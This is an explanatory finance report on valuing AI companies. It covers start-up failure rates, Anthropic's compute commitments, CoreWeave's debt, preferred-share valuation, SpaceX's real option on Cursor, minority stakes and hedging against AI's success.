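The best long record of business failure comes from the economists Amy Knaup and Merissa Piazza, who followed 212,182 American businesses founded in the spring of 1998. Pazos and *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* both use their figures. After seven years, 31% of all the businesses were still open, compared with 25% of those in the information sector, which includes technology. Those years included the dot-com crash, so the information sector's record is a rough guide to how often companies failed in an earlier technology boom.

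Official statistics mostly count shops and tradespeople. Faloppa (2026) warns that none of the American, European or British series separates start-ups of the kind venture capitalists fund from other new businesses, and that the American series counts a chain's new branch as a new business. That is one reason recent American figures look better, with about half of new establishments lasting five years, against 38% in the 1998 group.

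Failure rates for venture-backed companies depend heavily on how failure is defined. Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School studied more than 2,000 companies that raised venture money between 2004 and 2010. Investors lost everything in 30% to 40% of them and did not get all their money back in about three-quarters. *Valuing Start-Up Businesses* cites research by Gompers and colleagues (2010) that puts the chance of success at 21% for first-time founders and 30% for previously successful ones. Success there means reaching the stock market, so the other 79% for first-time founders includes companies that survived or were sold at a decent price.

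*Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2007) found that nearly half of the internet start-ups in its sample lasted five years, which is better than the period's reputation suggests. Shareholders could still lose heavily even if the company survived. Amazon's shares, for example, fell by more than 90% between 1999 and 2001. More recent evidence is more limited. Carta, which keeps share registers for private companies, counted 966 American start-ups that closed in 2024, up from 769 in 2023, but these counts don't show what proportion of start-ups failed.

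| Group | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses founded in 1998 | Closed within seven years | 69% |
| The same, information sector only | Closed within seven years | 75% |
| Venture-backed companies, 2004–2010 | Investors lost everything | 30–40% |
| Venture-backed companies, 2004–2010 | Investors did not recover all their money | about 75% |
| Dot-com start-ups | Closed within five years | just over half |

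These rates are a sensible starting point for a small AI start-up but a poor one for Anthropic, which has billions of dollars of monthly sales and a huge cash reserve. Its BB+ credit rating is a closer guide. Roughly one in ten companies rated around that level has defaulted within ten years. A 10% chance that the shares become worthless would lower the simplified model's valuation from $1.48 trillion to $1.33 trillion. But most companies with that rating sold familiar products in settled markets, so Anthropic's risk could well be higher.

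### A better model makes the product redundant

Ordinary software companies tend to lose customers gradually. *Zero or Hero*, a valuation framework that a venture investor's newsletter published in 2025, argues that AI companies can lose them almost at once. It proposes a "zero-value threshold", below which a company is worth only its staff and equipment. A product firm crosses the threshold when a general model can do the same job without it, and a model developer crosses it when free models catch up. The framework multiplies the usual price by 1 − D, where D is the risk of displacement:

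Value = yearly recurring revenue × multiple × (1 − D)

A coding tool with $10 million of revenue and a multiple of 15 would be worth $135 million if D is 0.1 and $15 million if D is 0.9. The article suggests 0.1 for a product that customers have built deeply into their work, and close to 0.9 for a thin layer on top of someone else's model.

Like a high discount rate, the formula can count the same risk twice. If the multiple of 15 comes from companies that buyers already consider vulnerable, it includes some displacement risk, and applying D counts that risk again. According to the article, the two don't overlap because multiples reflect growth and margins while D reflects technology, but buyers also consider technology when they choose a multiple.

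Its prediction for model developers has also held up badly so far. It estimated that free models trailed the best commercial ones by 5 to 22 months and that the gap was shrinking, and it argued that OpenAI was not worth $300 billion. OpenAI has since sought funding at more than four times that valuation, and Anthropic's revenue has multiplied. Many customers evidently pay for a lead of a few months. The warning is more convincing for product firms, which cannot easily stay ahead of a model they do not control.

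The gadget maker Humane's product was redundant almost from the start. In April 2024 the company launched the AI Pin, a $699 badge that answered spoken questions. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable, and a phone could already do most of what it offered. Humane soon tried to sell itself for $750 million to $1 billion. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for most of Humane's assets, about half of the $230 million that investors had put in.

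### Cheap models take the margin

A developer can keep its customers and still lose its profits if competition forces it to cut prices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many computing firms can offer the same one and compete on price. *The short seller's argument* (Chakravorti, 2026) cites an estimate that these models push down the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year. If a developer's prices fall 40% a year, usage has to grow 67% a year to keep its revenue level. Usage has grown much faster than that, but the developer depends on the growth continuing.

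Some businesses have already switched to cheaper open models, which Damodaran lists among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, along with OpenAI's gains and a shortage of computing capacity. ION Analytics describes a more severe scenario in which businesses trim their budgets and choose cheaper models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fight a price war over the few customers that still need the best ones. Anthropic would then not reach its projected 2028 revenue of about $200 billion, while the cost of training new models would stay high.

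Price cuts reduce profit faster than they reduce revenue. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of sales. If it had charged half as much for the same usage, computing would have taken 96 cents of each dollar, leaving 4 cents for staff and everything else. But lower prices would increase usage, and better chips and software would lower the cost of each answer. The risk is that prices fall faster than costs for a time.

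Lower margins alone seldom reduce a large company's value to zero. In PitchBook's worst case, with a gross margin below 35%, Anthropic would still be worth 19% to 30% of its $965 billion valuation. The shares become worthless when a company with such low margins also owes more than it can pay.

### The money stops and the bills continue

A young company that loses money needs new investment to survive. When Damodaran valued the carmaker Tesla in 2011, for *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms*, he forecast seven years of negative cash flow and about $2 billion of new capital to cover them. Tesla raised the money. Investors valued Argo AI, a developer of self-driving technology, at about $7 billion in 2020, but its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, closed it in October 2022 after it failed to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

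A company with flexible costs can shrink when funding is scarce. Anthropic has less room to do so because it has committed to buying computing for years ahead. The total it has committed to buy has risen with each filing, partly because the later figures cover more kinds of contract.

| Filing in 2026 | Commitments | Share that Anthropic may be able to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential prospectus, reported in September | $518 billion | about 20% |
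| Public prospectus, 26 October | $630 billion | about 30% |
| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | about 24% |

The first row comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, and the second from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). For the third row, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part with conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total a week later at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside the November totals.

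The contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. KSL reports that Anthropic must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," according to the prospectus. The $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom can end early only if one side defaults. But Anthropic can cancel most of its xAI agreement, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

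The table gives a rough estimate of how long Anthropic could last without new investors. It starts from $200 billion in cash, adds revenue for the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030, and subtracts the company's commitments. Tully expected the listing to lift its cash well above $200 billion. EconoTimes puts the commitments at $451.6 billion for the whole period and $70.7 billion for the first twelve months, which is slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. The table leaves out staff and all other costs.

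| Yearly revenue until 2030 | Cash left if Anthropic pays everything | Cash left if it cancels the whole xAI deal |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, the third-quarter rate | $37 billion | $122 billion |
| $34 billion, half that rate | −$107 billion | −$23 billion |

If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could probably get through to 2030 by cancelling the commitments it can and cutting other costs. It could not do so if revenue halved and stayed there, even if it had no staff to pay. A drop that large would be extreme for a company that grew 47% in its latest quarter, but Kahn reports that Anthropic tells investors it must expand revenue rapidly to meet these commitments.

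Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little computing, but might not earn enough to pay for it if it bought too much. According to EconoTimes, he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. Taken literally, this leaves up to a one in ten chance that revenue falls below the plan. That figure depends on Anthropic's own forecasts and may have changed as its computing commitments grew.

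A shortfall need not end in bankruptcy. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and would have few other customers who could use so much capacity at once, so they might accept lower payments or take new shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders could still lose nearly everything. If suppliers took 90% of the company in exchange for what it owed them, existing shareholders would own a tenth of a business already worth much less.

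### When lenders own most of the business

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, has financed its data centres largely with loans. It had debt of $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, and operating profit was $207 million. Interest was $846 million, about four times the operating profit, and the company lost $709 million.

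Debt magnifies the effect on shareholders of any change in the value of the business. Suppose CoreWeave's business is worth $100 billion. Lenders are owed $46.9 billion, so shareholders own the remaining $53.1 billion. If the business loses half its value, the shareholders' part falls 94% to $3.1 billion, while the lenders can still get all their money back. If it loses a little more, the shares are worth nothing, even though the data centres are running and customers are paying.

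CoreWeave has a $132.5 billion backlog of signed contracts, nearly three times its debt. It also has more cash available for interest than its operating profit suggests, because accountants deduct depreciation on chips it has already bought. But CoreWeave will collect the backlog only if its customers can pay, and many of them are AI companies. It also planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment in 2026, about three times its revenue for the year, so it depends on being able to borrow more.

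Lenders have become more selective. CoreWeave's finance chief said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current interest rates. A planned loan tied to customer contracts would carry an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the rate on its riskier bonds. Lenders accept the lower rate because money from those contracts goes to them first, which leaves less for shareholders if something goes wrong.

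Long leases carry the same risk as debt. Chakravorti notes that Oracle, which also rents out computing power, has $248 billion of data centre leases that last 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often last five years. If those customers do not renew, Oracle will owe rent on the buildings for another decade or more.

### Who takes what is left

Builder.ai, a London company that promised to build apps with AI, shows how quickly a creditor can end a business. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, at a valuation of around $1.5 billion. It then lowered its reported 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. In May 2025 a lender, Viola Credit, took $37 million from its accounts, and the company entered insolvency proceedings the same month. An outsider who thought they were paying 7 times revenue at that valuation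 was paying 27 times the corrected figure. Their shares also ranked behind every lender's claim.

At a private company, ordinary shareholders usually rank behind other shareholders too. Suppose investors pay $250 million for preferred shares that make up 25% of a company, which gives a headline valuation of $1 billion. If the company is sold, these investors can either take back their $250 million before ordinary shareholders receive anything or convert to ordinary shares and take 25% of the proceeds. The company also owes lenders $100 million.

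| Sale price | Lenders | Preferred shareholders | Ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $500 million | $100 million | $250 million | $150 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $475 million | $1,425 million |

The headline valuation gives the ordinary shares the same price as the preferred ones, which values the ordinary shares at $750 million. If the three sales are equally likely, the preferred shareholders get $308 million on average and the ordinary shareholders get $525 million. The preferred investors paid $250 million, a 19% discount to their average payout. At the same discount, the ordinary shares are worth $426 million and all the shares together are worth $676 million, so the $1 billion headline valuation is 48% too high.

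Gornall and Strebulaev also found an average overstatement of 48%, though the match is a coincidence. Their model covers many possible outcomes, including sales, failures and listings. The headline price of ordinary shares, which employees usually hold, was 56% too high on average. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies they studied fell below $1 billion.

The companies had often given their latest investors more than the simple protection in the example. These investors ranked ahead of every other shareholder at 30% of the companies, could block a listing at too low a price at 24%, and were guaranteed a minimum return in a listing at 15%. A company can therefore raise its headline valuation by offering investors better terms, even if the business has not improved. The estimated size of the overstatement depends on the researchers' model, especially on how widely it lets companies'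 values vary. But its direction follows from the contracts, because an ordinary share with none of these rights cannot be worth more than a preferred share that has them and can be converted into an ordinary share.

Most preferred shares turn into ordinary ones when a company lists, so if the company later fails, people who bought on the stock market are paid after lenders and suppliers but no longer after earlier investors. The conversion can cost other shareholders money. Square had promised its last private investors, who paid $15.46 a share, a 20% return at its listing. When it listed at $9 in November 2015, it had to give them extra shares worth about $93 million, which reduced everyone else's stake.

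## Buying an option on AI growth: why a large company pays for a stake

A large company that wants to buy a young AI business, but knows the business's shares could easily become worthless, can pay a smaller sum now for the right to buy it later, when it knows more. This right is a call option, which lets the holder buy something at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until an agreed date, without any obligation to do so. Suppose an investor pays $5 for the right to buy a share at $50 within a year. If the share is worth $70 by then, the investor buys it and gains $15 after subtracting the $5 paid for the option. If it is worth $10, the investor doesn't buy it and loses only the $5.

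In 1977 the finance professor Stewart Myers applied this idea to whole companies in a paper on corporate borrowing. He divided a company's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later. If a project will cost I and turns out to be worth V, the company can invest and gain V − I if V exceeds I, or skip the project if it doesn't, like the holder of a call option. Myers called such opportunities real options. The term now covers any right, without an obligation, to make a business investment later on known terms.

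Myers used the idea to explain why companies with many growth opportunities tend to borrow little. Shareholders will not put $60 million into a project worth $70 million if $20 million of the proceeds would go to lenders who would otherwise not be repaid that money. A company with heavy debts can therefore lose good opportunities.

An option is worth more when the possible outcomes are further apart, even if their average stays the same. The table shows this for an option to buy a share at $50, before subtracting the option's price. The two values in each of the last two rows are equally likely.

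| Value of the share later | Average value | Average gain from the option |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | $50 | $0 |
| $60 or $40 | $50 | $5 |
| $90 or $10 | $50 | $20 |

The option holder keeps the larger gain in the last row and avoids the larger loss. Someone who owned the share outright would have $50 on average in every row. Uncertainty usually lowers the value of an investment, but it raises the value of an option, which makes options attractive to a company that thinks AI might become enormous but isn't sure.

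### What SpaceX and Cursor agreed

On 21 April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The option ran until the end of 2026. Investors had valued Cursor at $2.5 billion in January 2025 and $29.3 billion that November. The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* reports that in April 2026 Cursor was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of more than $50 billion, and that it had earlier turned down approaches from OpenAI.

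Cursor was short of computing power to train its own coding model, Composer, and SpaceX had some of the world's largest data centres. SpaceX, in turn, had no coding product to rival OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. It also expected to improve its Grok models using records of how programmers use Cursor, according to its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing.

Reports disagreed about what the $10 billion was for. SpaceX's announcement made it sound like payment for work, while Fortune (2026) called it a termination fee. The prospectus splits it into a $1.5 billion fee for ending the option agreement and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under a separate computing agreement. SpaceX would owe both if it gave up the option, or if it seriously broke the option agreement and Cursor ended it. The larger fee is called a payment for services, but it too works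 like a penalty for abandoning the purchase, because SpaceX would owe it only if the purchase fell through.

SpaceX would not owe the $10 billion if it bought Cursor. If owning Cursor is worth V billion dollars to SpaceX, its result in billions is V − 60 if it buys and −10 if it does not, so buying is better when V is more than 50. If V were 52, SpaceX should buy Cursor for $60 billion, because it would lose $8 billion by buying and $10 billion by refusing.

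The result can also be written another way:

Result = −10 + the larger of (V − 50) and 0

This is what SpaceX would get if it paid $10 billion on the first day for an ordinary call option with an exercise price of $50 billion.

### Buying now or waiting

Suppose there is a 40% chance that Cursor will be worth $100 billion to SpaceX and a 60% chance that it will be worth $20 billion. The average is $52 billion. The table compares an outright purchase in April with the option, assuming that SpaceX learns which case is true before it has to decide and ignoring the few months' delay.

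| | Cursor worth $100 billion | Cursor worth $20 billion | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at once for $60 billion | gain of $40 billion | loss of $40 billion | loss of $8 billion |
| Use the option | gain of $40 billion | loss of $10 billion | gain of $10 billion |

The option turns a bad purchase into a good one by reducing the loss in the worse case. To break even, SpaceX would need at least a 50% chance of the good case with an outright purchase, but only 20% with the option.

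These odds are invented, but a rule of thumb from option pricing gives a rough check on the $10 billion. When the exercise price equals what the asset is worth today:

Option value ≈ 0.4 × asset value × volatility × √years

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the asset's value. If Cursor was worth $50 billion in April and SpaceX had about 0.7 years to decide, the option was worth about $5 billion at 30% volatility and $10 billion at 60%. A large, stable company might have volatility of around 30%. Cursor's valuation had tripled between June and November 2025, and programmers could switch to a competitor quickly, so 60% seems plausible. But the rule assumes that investors can freely trade the asset, which nobody could do with Cursor's shares, and it treats the price of a funding round as the company's true value.

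The fixed price also protected SpaceX from the risk of paying extra for improvements that its own computing had made possible. SpaceX was lending its data centres to Cursor, which it hoped to buy, and better models would make Cursor more valuable. If SpaceX exercised the option, it would keep any increase in Cursor's value above $60 billion.

### Paying in shares

SpaceX had agreed to pay in new shares worth $60 billion, valued at their average closing price over the seven trading days before completion, so a higher share price would reduce the number it had to issue. It sold shares to investors at $135 in its listing on 12 June, and by 15 June the price was $192.46. Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, calculated that the purchase would take about 312 million shares at the higher price. At $135 it would have taken 444 million.

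SpaceX's shareholders had to give up part of their company to buy Cursor. Before the listing, Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*, put that part at about 3.5%, and the rise in the share price reduced it to about 2.4%. Lazarus also wrote that in theory the deal had cost Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, almost nothing, because SpaceX's total value had risen by more than ten times Cursor's price. But the shareholders would have had that gain without buying Cursor.

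The saving did not last, because SpaceX's shares had fallen roughly 50% from their June peak of $211 by early August (Fortune, 2026) and recovered only partly before the deal closed. SpaceX issued or set aside 391 million shares, about 3% of the company, for Cursor's shareholders and for staff whose stock units had vested. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that this total excludes unvested stock units and options, which may add more shares later. Because the contract fixed a dollar amount, the falling share price did not reduce what Cursor's owners received, but it did dilute SpaceX's existing shareholders more.

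A stronger argument for paying in shares is that the shares may have been overpriced. If a share is worth less than its market price, the buyer gives up less than $60 billion:

Real cost = $60 billion × value of a share / market price of a share

Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a note on the purchase, estimated that SpaceX shares were worth $62 each. Damodaran's June valuation works out to about $100 a share. The table's August price of about $140 is calculated from a Morgan Stanley report on the deal, in which the optimistic scenario of $600 a share was 330% above the market price.

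| Estimated value of one SpaceX share | Real cost at $192, mid-June | Real cost at $140, August |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, $62 | $19 billion | $27 billion |
| Damodaran, about $100 | $31 billion | $43 billion |

Once SpaceX had listed, it would have had to pay the $10 billion fee in cash. If Morningstar was right about the shares, SpaceX's choice at June's share price was to give up $19 billion of real value for Cursor or pay $10 billion and get nothing more. Buying looked better if Cursor was worth more than about $9 billion. The share price later fell, which raised that figure to about $17 billion, but SpaceX had already committed to buying.

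The low threshold doesn't make Cursor a bargain. The gain comes from issuing overpriced shares, whatever SpaceX buys with them. If SpaceX could have sold the same new shares to investors for $60 billion in cash, it could have kept the cash or bought something better. But SpaceX had just raised $86.2 billion in its listing, and trying to sell another $60 billion of shares soon afterwards would probably have lowered the price. An acquisition may have been the only practical way to use so many overpriced shares at once.

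### An early decision

SpaceX announced its purchase of Cursor on 16 June, four days after its listing. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?*, citing the merger agreement, reports that Cursor had granted the exclusive option on 19 April and that SpaceX exercised it before signing the agreement. SpaceX therefore exercised the option less than two months into a term of more than eight months.

A company that exercises its option early gives up the chance to learn more. In the example with values of $100 billion and $20 billion, a company that exercises before finding out which value is right loses $8 billion on average, the same as an outright buyer. Waiting to find out was worth $18 billion. So either SpaceX already knew enough by June to expect a good result, or it saw some advantage in owning Cursor sooner.

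There are reasons to believe both. Cursor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in February. Lazarus puts it at $4 billion by June, although Nordqvist cites a Reuters figure of $2.6 billion that covers only business customers. SpaceX also had private access to the joint research. Its shares were trading far above the offer price, so June looked like a good time to pay with them, even though the contract would not set the number of shares until closing.

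### PitchBook's objection and the reply

Two days after the April announcement, Granda (2026) treated the deal as another sign that SpaceX was spending too much on AI in a PitchBook note, *SpaceX x Cursor*. SpaceX had acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025 without catching up with the leading developers. Granda argued that SpaceX would not need to pay $10 billion to $60 billion for an outside team if xAI's models were competitive. He asked whether the money would be better spent on rockets and satellite internet, where SpaceX already had growing businesses.

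Granda was less worried about the price, which was 30 times Cursor's run-rate revenue of $2 billion. He called it "rich but not irrational" and described the $10 billion payment as a hedge. He expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if it succeeded in training a leading coding model on SpaceX's computers. SpaceX committed to the purchase before the public could judge whether Cursor had done so. Grok 4.6, an early result of the joint training, came out on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed.

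He also warned that the purchase could damage what made Cursor popular, which was that programmers could use whichever company's model suited their work. SpaceX would have a reason to push them towards Grok. If that drove customers away, Cursor would be worth less to SpaceX than it had been as an independent company.

The best reply is that xAI was behind, and that a company with powerful data centres but no popular coding tool may gain more from buying one than a company that already has its own. The purchase can therefore be both an admission of weakness and a sensible way to fix it. Granda was more favourable in June, when he told Lazarus that Cursor was among the fastest-growing assets in business AI. He said that buying it with expensive shares was an easy way to stop a rival owning it, almost regardless of whether Composer ever became a leading model.

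Morgan Stanley made a more ambitious case. Its analyst argued that as models become better at writing code, more of the profit may go to whoever owns the data and the tool that programmers use. Forrester (2026), in *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition*, quotes the bank's estimate that Cursor will have $33 billion of annual recurring revenue in 2030. If investors require a return of 15% a year, a $60 billion investment in August 2026 has to be worth about $111 billion by the end of 2030. With $33 billion of revenue, Cursor would reach that value at about 3.4 times revenue. Reaching that revenue would be hard, because it requires growth of nearly 60% a year from Cursor's level in autumn 2026.

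Morningstar thought the purchase was roughly neutral. It lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value from $63 a share to $62 but raised its best-case value from $154 to $169. The extra $15 a share comes to roughly $200 billion across about 13 billion shares. On this view, the purchase adds a lot if everything goes well but slightly reduces the average result, which is a poor return for shareholders who do not particularly want more risk.

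### What became of Cursor

After the sale, Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million of revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is about $4.6 billion a year, which makes the purchase price 13 times annual revenue instead of 30. Revenue at that rate would also add about 45% to what SpaceX's AI division took in during the second quarter. But SpaceX has not published Cursor's profit, and the division made an operating loss of $1.26 billion that quarter while spending $15.83 billion on equipment.

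On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, notes that some developers had chosen Cursor because it seemed neutral between models. Neutrality was also Granda's concern in April. So far SpaceX has kept support for models from Anthropic and Google, along with several open-weight ones.

The larger threat to that choice has come from a competitor, OpenAI, which said in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It then extended the access without giving a new end date, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports. The purchase itself made one of Cursor's main suppliers less reliable, because OpenAI is now supplying a rival instead of an independent customer. Cursor was renamed too recently to tell whether users will leave.

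### What a minority stake gives

Most large technology companies have bought minority stakes (less than half of the shares) in AI developers rather than whole companies. Court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat, and that its agreement capped the stake at 15%. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of the company, worth about $135 billion. Later share sales have changed these percentages.

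People often call such stakes options on AI. As with an option, the investor cannot lose more on the shares than it paid for them, but the gains work differently. Suppose SpaceX had spent $10 billion on a fifth of Cursor at a valuation of $50 billion, with the same odds as before. The stake would be worth $20 billion in the good case and $4 billion in the bad one.

| Use of $10 billion | Good case (40%) | Bad case (60%) | Average result |
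|---|---|---|---|
| Option to buy all of Cursor for $60 billion | gain of $40 billion | loss of $10 billion | gain of $10 billion |
| One-fifth of Cursor's shares | gain of $10 billion | loss of $6 billion | gain of $0.4 billion |

The stake is safer because it keeps some value in the bad case and does not expire. But if the company succeeds, the investor owns only a fifth of it. Buying the rest after good news would cost $80 billion at the new price, and the other owners might refuse to sell.

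Investors often also negotiate the right to buy enough shares in each new funding round to keep their percentage of the company, though they must pay that round's price. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. In October 2025, for example, the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, provided OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. Convertible notes, which Amazon used for its first investments in Anthropic, combine a loan with a right to exchange it for shares. If the contract sets the terms of that exchange in advance, the right becomes more valuable as the company does.

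A minority stake also has practical advantages over control. The developer can keep selling to the investor's competitors, and other companies can invest in it. Google and Amazon, for instance, compete in cloud computing, and each might have objected if the other had bought all of Anthropic. A large company may also want a stake as a hedge if AI's success would hurt its existing businesses.

### Investors who sell to the company they fund

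Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent computing power to the developers they own shares in. Anthropic has made large commitments to buy from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A supplier can therefore profit from a developer's orders, and its stake in the developer gains value if the developer does well.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then spends $40 billion renting the cloud company's computers. If the cloud company keeps a quarter of that as profit, it has earned back what it paid for the shares, even if they never rise in value. This makes a high price for the stake easier to defend. But the profit counts as a return on the stake only if the cloud company would not have earned it without investing. When computing is scarce, another customer might have rented the same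 capacity at the same price.

The cloud company may also lose more than its stake, because the limit on its losses as a shareholder doesn't cover its losses as a supplier. If it has built $30 billion of data centres for the developer and can recover only half of that after the developer fails, it loses $15 billion on the buildings and chips as well as the $10 billion of shares.

Some of the money can also return to the investor. If the developer spends the whole $10 billion investment on the investor's computing, the investor reports $10 billion more revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. The computing and the answers the models produce with it are real, so the arrangement is not inherently fake. Whether it eventually makes money depends on the developer's own customers.

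Nvidia supplies chips to much of the AI sector and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune reported that Nvidia recorded a $16 billion gain on such investments in one quarter. Such a gain comes from higher valuations, and Nvidia would not receive the cash until it sold the shares. A fall in AI spending would probably lower those valuations and Nvidia's chip sales together.

SpaceX earns money from Anthropic's growth more simply, by selling it computing. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, unless either side cancels. SpaceX gains nothing under these agreements if Anthropic's shares rise, but it gets paid long before a shareholder would see any profit. Anthropic's models compete with Grok and also run inside SpaceX's own coding tool.

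### When the option argument fails

Paying $10 billion to wait makes sense only if nobody else can buy the company during the wait and the option holder is willing to walk away after bad news. The table shows the Cursor example again, removing one condition at a time.

| | Good case (40%) | Bad case (60%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | gain of $40 billion | loss of $10 billion | gain of $10 billion |
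| Rivals can bid the price up to $100 billion | no gain | loss of $10 billion | loss of $6 billion |
| The holder buys whatever happens | gain of $40 billion | loss of $40 billion | loss of $8 billion |

SpaceX met the first condition because it had an exclusive option at a fixed price. A company that only invests early in a promising field doesn't meet it, because its competitors can invest too. If AI coding tools prove very profitable, the price of every good tool will rise before the company can buy one cheaply.

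The second condition is harder to judge because it depends on how executives behave. They may have praised the target in public or built their plans around it, and most would be reluctant to admit that they spent $10 billion on something they no longer want. In the example, SpaceX would have to walk away in at least 44% of the bad cases to break even. Musk held about 82% of the votes after the listing, so other shareholders could not have stopped a purchase he wanted. SpaceX never published a result that would have made it refuse. It exercised the option in June, giving up its right to refuse before outsiders had seen a jointly trained model.

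Without these conditions, buyers can use the word "option" to justify any price. A 1% chance that a business will be worth $10 trillion seems to justify paying $100 billion for it, and no evidence available today can show that the chance is really 0.1%. Buyers can also count the same success twice. A DCF that averages over good and bad scenarios already includes the chance that AI becomes enormous. Adding a separate "option value" for that chance is correct only if the forecast left out a later decision by the company, such as whether to build or buy something.

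Anyone who calls an AI investment an option should therefore be able to name its exercise price, its expiry date and some reason why competitors can't buy the same thing. Google's shares in Anthropic had none of these in the terms reported in 2025. They may still have been an excellent investment, but an analyst should value them as shares, using the same forecasts of revenue, margins and failure as for any other shareholder's stake.

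## Holding AI shares as a hedge against AI's success

A software company can have a good reason to buy shares in an AI developer even if it expects to lose money on them. If AI succeeds, the company may lose customers, but the developer's shares should rise at the same time, so the purchase works much like an insurance policy. Such a purchase is a bull-case hedge, though this is not a standard term in finance. It is a holding that gains value in the bull case, bought by someone whose other assets would lose value in it. The bull case is the scenario in which AI demand and profits grow as optimists expect.

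A hedger buys AI shares now and accepts the result, unlike SpaceX, whose option on Cursor let it decide later whether to buy. The same shares can be a hedge for an owner whose losses elsewhere they would offset and a bet for an owner with no such losses.

### What the protection costs

A software company might be worth 100 if AI disappoints and 60 if AI booms. If it spends 8 on a stake in AI developers that pays back five times its cost, or 40, in a boom and nothing otherwise, the company will be worth 92 either way.

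| | AI disappoints | AI booms |
|---|---|---|
| Software business | 100 | 60 |
| Cost of the stake | −8 | −8 |
| Payout from the stake | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 92 | 92 |

The right stake is the loss it has to cover divided by the payout per dollar, which here is 40 / 5 = 8. A stake of 4 would remove half the risk and leave the company with 96 or 76.

If the chance of a boom is 15%, the stake costs 8 and pays 6 on average, so the hedge loses 2 on average. The company is worth 94 on average without the stake and 92 for certain with it. The stake would cover its cost on average only if the chance of a boom were at least 20%.

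Homeowners accept a similar average loss when they insure against fire. A company needs a more specific reason to hedge, since its shareholders can spread their money over many businesses. One good reason is that a fall to 60 could cause further damage. Lenders might charge more, skilled staff might leave, and customers might avoid a supplier that could soon close. If that damage would cost the company more than 13.3 in a boom, preventing it is worth more than 2 on average, and the hedge raises the company's expected value.

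Protection becomes more expensive as AI shares rise. If the stake only doubles in a boom, the company has to spend 20 to cover the same loss, which leaves it with 80 whether or not the boom happens. At a 15% chance of a boom, the hedge costs 14 on average instead of 2. A fivefold rise from Anthropic's first closing price would value Anthropic at nearly $9 trillion. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company in August, was worth just over $5 trillion, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). Anyone who starts hedging now probably needs a much larger stake than an investor who bought in 2023.

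### Shares that fell because AI might work

*A New Kind of AI Worry*, from the Kent Clark Center, describes how some investors began to worry in early 2026 that AI would work too well. For most of the AI boom, investors had worried that it would earn too little. Software companies were an obvious concern. Many of them charge per seat, meaning for each employee who uses a program, and a customer whose AI agents do the work needs fewer employees. Customers might also have AI write a replacement for the program.

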